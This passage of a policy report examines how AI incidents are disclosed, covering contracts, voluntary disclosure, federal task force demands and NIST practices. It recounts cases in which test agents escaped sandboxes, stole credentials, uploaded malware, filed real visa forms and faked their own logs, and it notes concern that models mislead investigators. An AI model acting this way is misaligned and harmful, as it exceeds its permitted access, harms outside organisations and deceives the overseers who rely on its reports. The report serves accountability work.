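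Customers can also ask for too many notices. A company with 40 suppliers that each send five notices a month would receive about ten every working day. A special term may not be worth the trouble for low-risk uses. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* gives the example of a content-generation tool that uses no personal data and whose worst failure would be a poor marketing campaign. Most of the EU clauses would be irrelevant to that tool or repeat the supplier's standard terms.

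A contract normally protects only the parties to it, and this is the most serious limit of a notification term. A contract could give outsiders a right to notice, but few suppliers would make an enforceable promise to everyone on the internet. If every OpenAI customer had signed the sample term, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to warn customers running agents with similar permissions on the same model. Those contracts would not have required it to notify Hugging Face, the company its agents had attacked.

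## Voluntary notification to governments, affected parties and the public

Much of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from voluntary notification, in which a company or victim reports an event without a legal duty to do so. When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, no contract required it to tell the public, and California officials later concluded that state law did not require even a confidential report.

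A developer can notify a government agency, the party its model affected, other developers or the public. Once notified, the affected party can change its passwords and repair the damage, an agency can warn other likely targets, and other developers can check their own tests for the same fault. A public notice lets customers and reporters compare companies, but it may also show attackers where a weakness is, so it normally contains less detail than a private one.

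California's SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold. Read literally, this covers almost nothing, because the definitions of all four kinds of critical safety incident refer to a frontier model, which is a model above that threshold. The legislature presumably meant equivalent events, such as a smaller model escaping its user's control and injuring someone. SB 53 does not encourage reports of harmless events involving larger models, so a developer that told Cal OES about an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be doing more than the law encourages.

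### How one disclosure led to another

Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July to look for similar events because of OpenAI's announcement, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three intrusions the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

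Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had not broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they mostly took real computers for part of the exercise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the target was real, and it carried on.
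- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public registry for the Python programming language. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This is the best evidence for notifying affected parties directly. A public announcement would not have helped a company that did not know it was a victim, and the company could have kept using stolen passwords for months.

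In September Anthropic published the results of a search of 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as it had searched for its July report. The Next Web describes four incidents, three of which match those in the July report, so the larger search added only one. All four came from tests that the same outside contractor had built. Anthropic separately disclosed that models had exploited configuration errors inside its test environments without compromising any outside system. None of the state laws would have required a report of these near misses.

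In mid-September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting "AI misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, and disclosed six more cases, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The Insider reports that OpenAI also disclosed unplanned contact between its agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

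The 19 published cases are less than a quarter of the 80 losses of control that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI admitted to his office. The two figures may be counts of different things. Anthropic's July report, for example, described six test runs as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. OpenAI could have described several losses of control as one case, or published more cases after mid-October. Without a common counting rule, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from OpenAI choosing which cases to publish.

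### The visa applications

On Friday 9 October Anthropic published a report on less serious events in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. It had first looked for other intrusions as severe as those it had already reported and found none, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). It then widened the search to milder cases.

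In one case, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. According to Search Engine Journal, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. A State Department official said the department had received 19 applications in August and one in May (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not hacked any of its systems.

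Accounts differ on how long the applications went unnoticed. PJ Media dates the first 19 to August 2025, which would mean Anthropic took more than 13 months to tell the State Department. Hoefer places the applications "across May and August", which suggests that all of them date from 2026. In that case, the August batch was five to ten weeks old. A delay of a year would suggest that nobody had been checking these tests.

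None of the state laws required Anthropic to report the applications, since nobody was injured and there is no public evidence that the model deceived its developer. The applications caused no harm, but they would probably count as a full control incident rather than a near miss under the October federal guidance, because the model had already gone beyond its task.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip on 7 October, the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October, and a White House task force on 9 October, the day it published. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the company notified every agency involved.

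The published report did not name the organisations. Anthropic said some of them had requested this. The State Department supplied the number of visa applications, and the Philadelphia police issued their own press release. If both had stayed silent, readers would have known only that one model had submitted a real government form and another had sent a false tip to an unnamed police department.

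The other cases are harder to assess for the same reason. In one, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands and finish a calculation. In another, Mythos 5 took access tokens, the codes that unlock an online service, from a local government's property map and reached data that normally costs money. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check with the university or the local government because they don't know which ones were involved. There is still a good reason for anonymity, because naming an organisation with a known flaw could attract attackers before it fixes the flaw.

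### What the federal government asks for

The Trump administration's arrangements for AI incident reporting, which use its term "super intelligence" for AI, began with an accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators or set a reporting deadline. President Trump called it "morally binding".

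In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. On 9 October, after hearing from Anthropic, its leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

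The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It assigned one of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The White House's account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices.

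| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Penalty for ignoring it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Find and fix safety problems; accept independent assessments | None in law | OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors |
| Task force's demand, 9 October | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | None stated | No definition of an incident |
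| Michael's reporting system, assigned 15 October | Give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Not settled | Still in development in early November |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, 16 October | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | None | In use as guidance; severity scores left for future work |

The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after the October meeting, to settle its approach. Until then, a developer that wants to comply with the demand must decide for itself which events are incidents. Taken literally, "incidents involving their models" could include every harmful chatbot answer, and no company would report all of those to the White House.

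A government demand can influence companies even when no statute backs it. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company might persuade a judge that export law was not meant to punish slow incident reports, but it could lose foreign sales while waiting for a ruling. That threat probably matters more to a large developer than a $1 million fine under SB 53. It is also less predictable, because officials can decide after the event what counted as cooperation.

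NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is much more specific. It covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its examples of control incidents include agents that operate physical machinery or make payments without authorisation.

The three reporting practices cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies invite reports to NIST and the NSA, and ask companies to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They want companies to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend that developers set up channels for receiving incident reports from outsiders.

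CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the agencies' ten practices the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, since one of the practices covers coordination with affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, so a company attacked by an AI agent gains no right to a notice, a notification deadline or a copy of the logs.

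Michael's system and the practices may also overlap awkwardly. Hoefer observes that the task force is interested in many kinds of incidents, including jailbreaks, while the practices focus on agents that cross a boundary on their own initiative. If an attacker's hidden instructions made an agent leak files, a company might tell Michael's office but not NIST. If the agent leaked the files without such instructions, the company could end up reporting the same event to Michael, CISA, NIST and the NSA.

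Governments also need staff to read the reports. Delo puts the yearly budget of NIST's AI centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. The same article describes a September agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents between the two governments. Neither government can pass on incidents that its own companies have not reported to it, and no US federal law requires companies to report them.

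### Sharing between developers

The July disclosures are a good example of how developers can learn from each other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called CyberGym. Anthropic had also used CyberGym, so it audited its own records of that test with particular care. Anthropic also named Irregular, the contractor whose test environments had the open internet connection, so any other developer that had hired Irregular could check for the same error.

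Companies can also share such details privately. The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Under the White House accord, companies are also to meet regularly to discuss best practices, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

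A private exchange can include information that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and describing it publicly before the software's maker had fixed it would have helped criminals. But a private exchange reaches only its members. If the developers of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shared a confidential bulletin saying that agents were escaping from tests, it would not have reached Hugging Face, or a university or state agency whose website an agent was about to use.

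Private sharing also lets a company read everyone else's incident reports while staying silent about its own. A forum can expel members that never contribute, but it would first have to know that they had incidents to report. An independent body could find out by examining every member's logs, although competitors might be reluctant to let it in.

No American or European law fills this gap. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents across the industry. Participants at NIST's May workshop recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. If every report gave the model version, the type of test environment and the date of detection, an engineer could search 50 reports for a particular fault in minutes.

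### Databases and reports from outsiders

Outsiders have found several incidents without help from the developer. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents breached, as well as from the developers' own announcements.

Public databases collect these accounts. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on press coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Researchers can search both for earlier cases of a particular failure, including those involving small models and ordinary deployers, which the state laws do not cover.

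These databases are a poor guide to how often incidents happen. An event that reporters never hear about is unlikely to enter them, and a famous company's minor mistake may get more coverage than an unknown company's serious one. Publication dates can also mislead, since most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June but became public months later. A chart by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, after some of the tests responsible had already stopped.

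Members of the public can also report to Cal OES, but the agency must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The form has a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which outsiders will often be unable to answer. If Hugging Face had filed a report in July, it could have described the attack in detail, but it could not have known that the agents had faked their own logs, the fact that matters most under SB 53's deception provision.

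Developers receive some reports directly. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page, for example, describes a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities. A form like this works best for people who already know whose model was responsible.

For some incidents, no developer can notify anyone. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used AI models that anyone can download to power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The company that released such a model would not see an attack that used it. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for recording and limiting conflicts of interest, since the people who document an incident may work for whoever caused it.

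### Why companies disclose and why they hold back

A developer has good reason to disclose an incident when the victim is likely to find out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the breach when OpenAI came forward, and a long silence would have looked much worse once somebody traced the agents to OpenAI. Disclosure also lets the company give its own explanation first.

Developers have less financial reason to disclose an incident that nobody is likely to notice. Suppose that telling a victim would cost a developer $2 million in legal fees, compensation and bad publicity, while being caught hiding the incident would cost $15 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent if the chance of discovery were below about 13%. That chance may often be low, since the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Anthropic deserves credit for telling them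 anyway, but a system that relies on companies to act against their financial interest will miss incidents at companies that are unwilling to do so.

Voluntary disclosure can also draw official criticism and be cited in lawsuits. On the day Anthropic told the task force about its incidents, officials publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". California's attorney general referred to OpenAI's October disclosure about its monitoring in his lawsuit within weeks. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has pointed to product-liability law as one way to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

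A company that never searched its logs has avoided these problems. Officials could change that by asking all laboratories, not only those that came forward, what they searched and what they found. Safe harbours would also help by limiting how others can use a report made promptly and honestly.

Developers that don't disclose incidents also face legal risks. The attorney general's case against OpenAI, for example, rests partly on the company's public assurances. A developer that discloses no incidents and makes no claims about safety may be hard to sue on that ground, but companies that sell AI to hospitals and governments can hardly avoid making promises about safety.

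A company that reports voluntarily still chooses which incidents to disclose, when to disclose them and how to describe them. Anthropic's July report shows how much the description can matter. The company concluded that the three intrusions were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models believed they were in a simulation. That explanation fits the open internet connection and the misleading instructions, but it fits less well with Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised that a target was real.

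Readers can make this criticism only because Anthropic published the details. It also promised to release a lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review with METR. But much of the evidence about what the models believed comes from their own written reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation, partly because its computers gave the year as 2026. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for successful results, can give them an incentive to mislead investigators. Investigators therefore need to check a model's account of its motives against what it did.

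Independent assessors can reduce a company's control over the account of an incident. In November OpenAI announced agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will publish its findings, although it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The company acknowledged that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements' value for incident reporting will depend on whether an assessor that finds an undisclosed escape in the logs can tell the victim and the government without asking OpenAI first.
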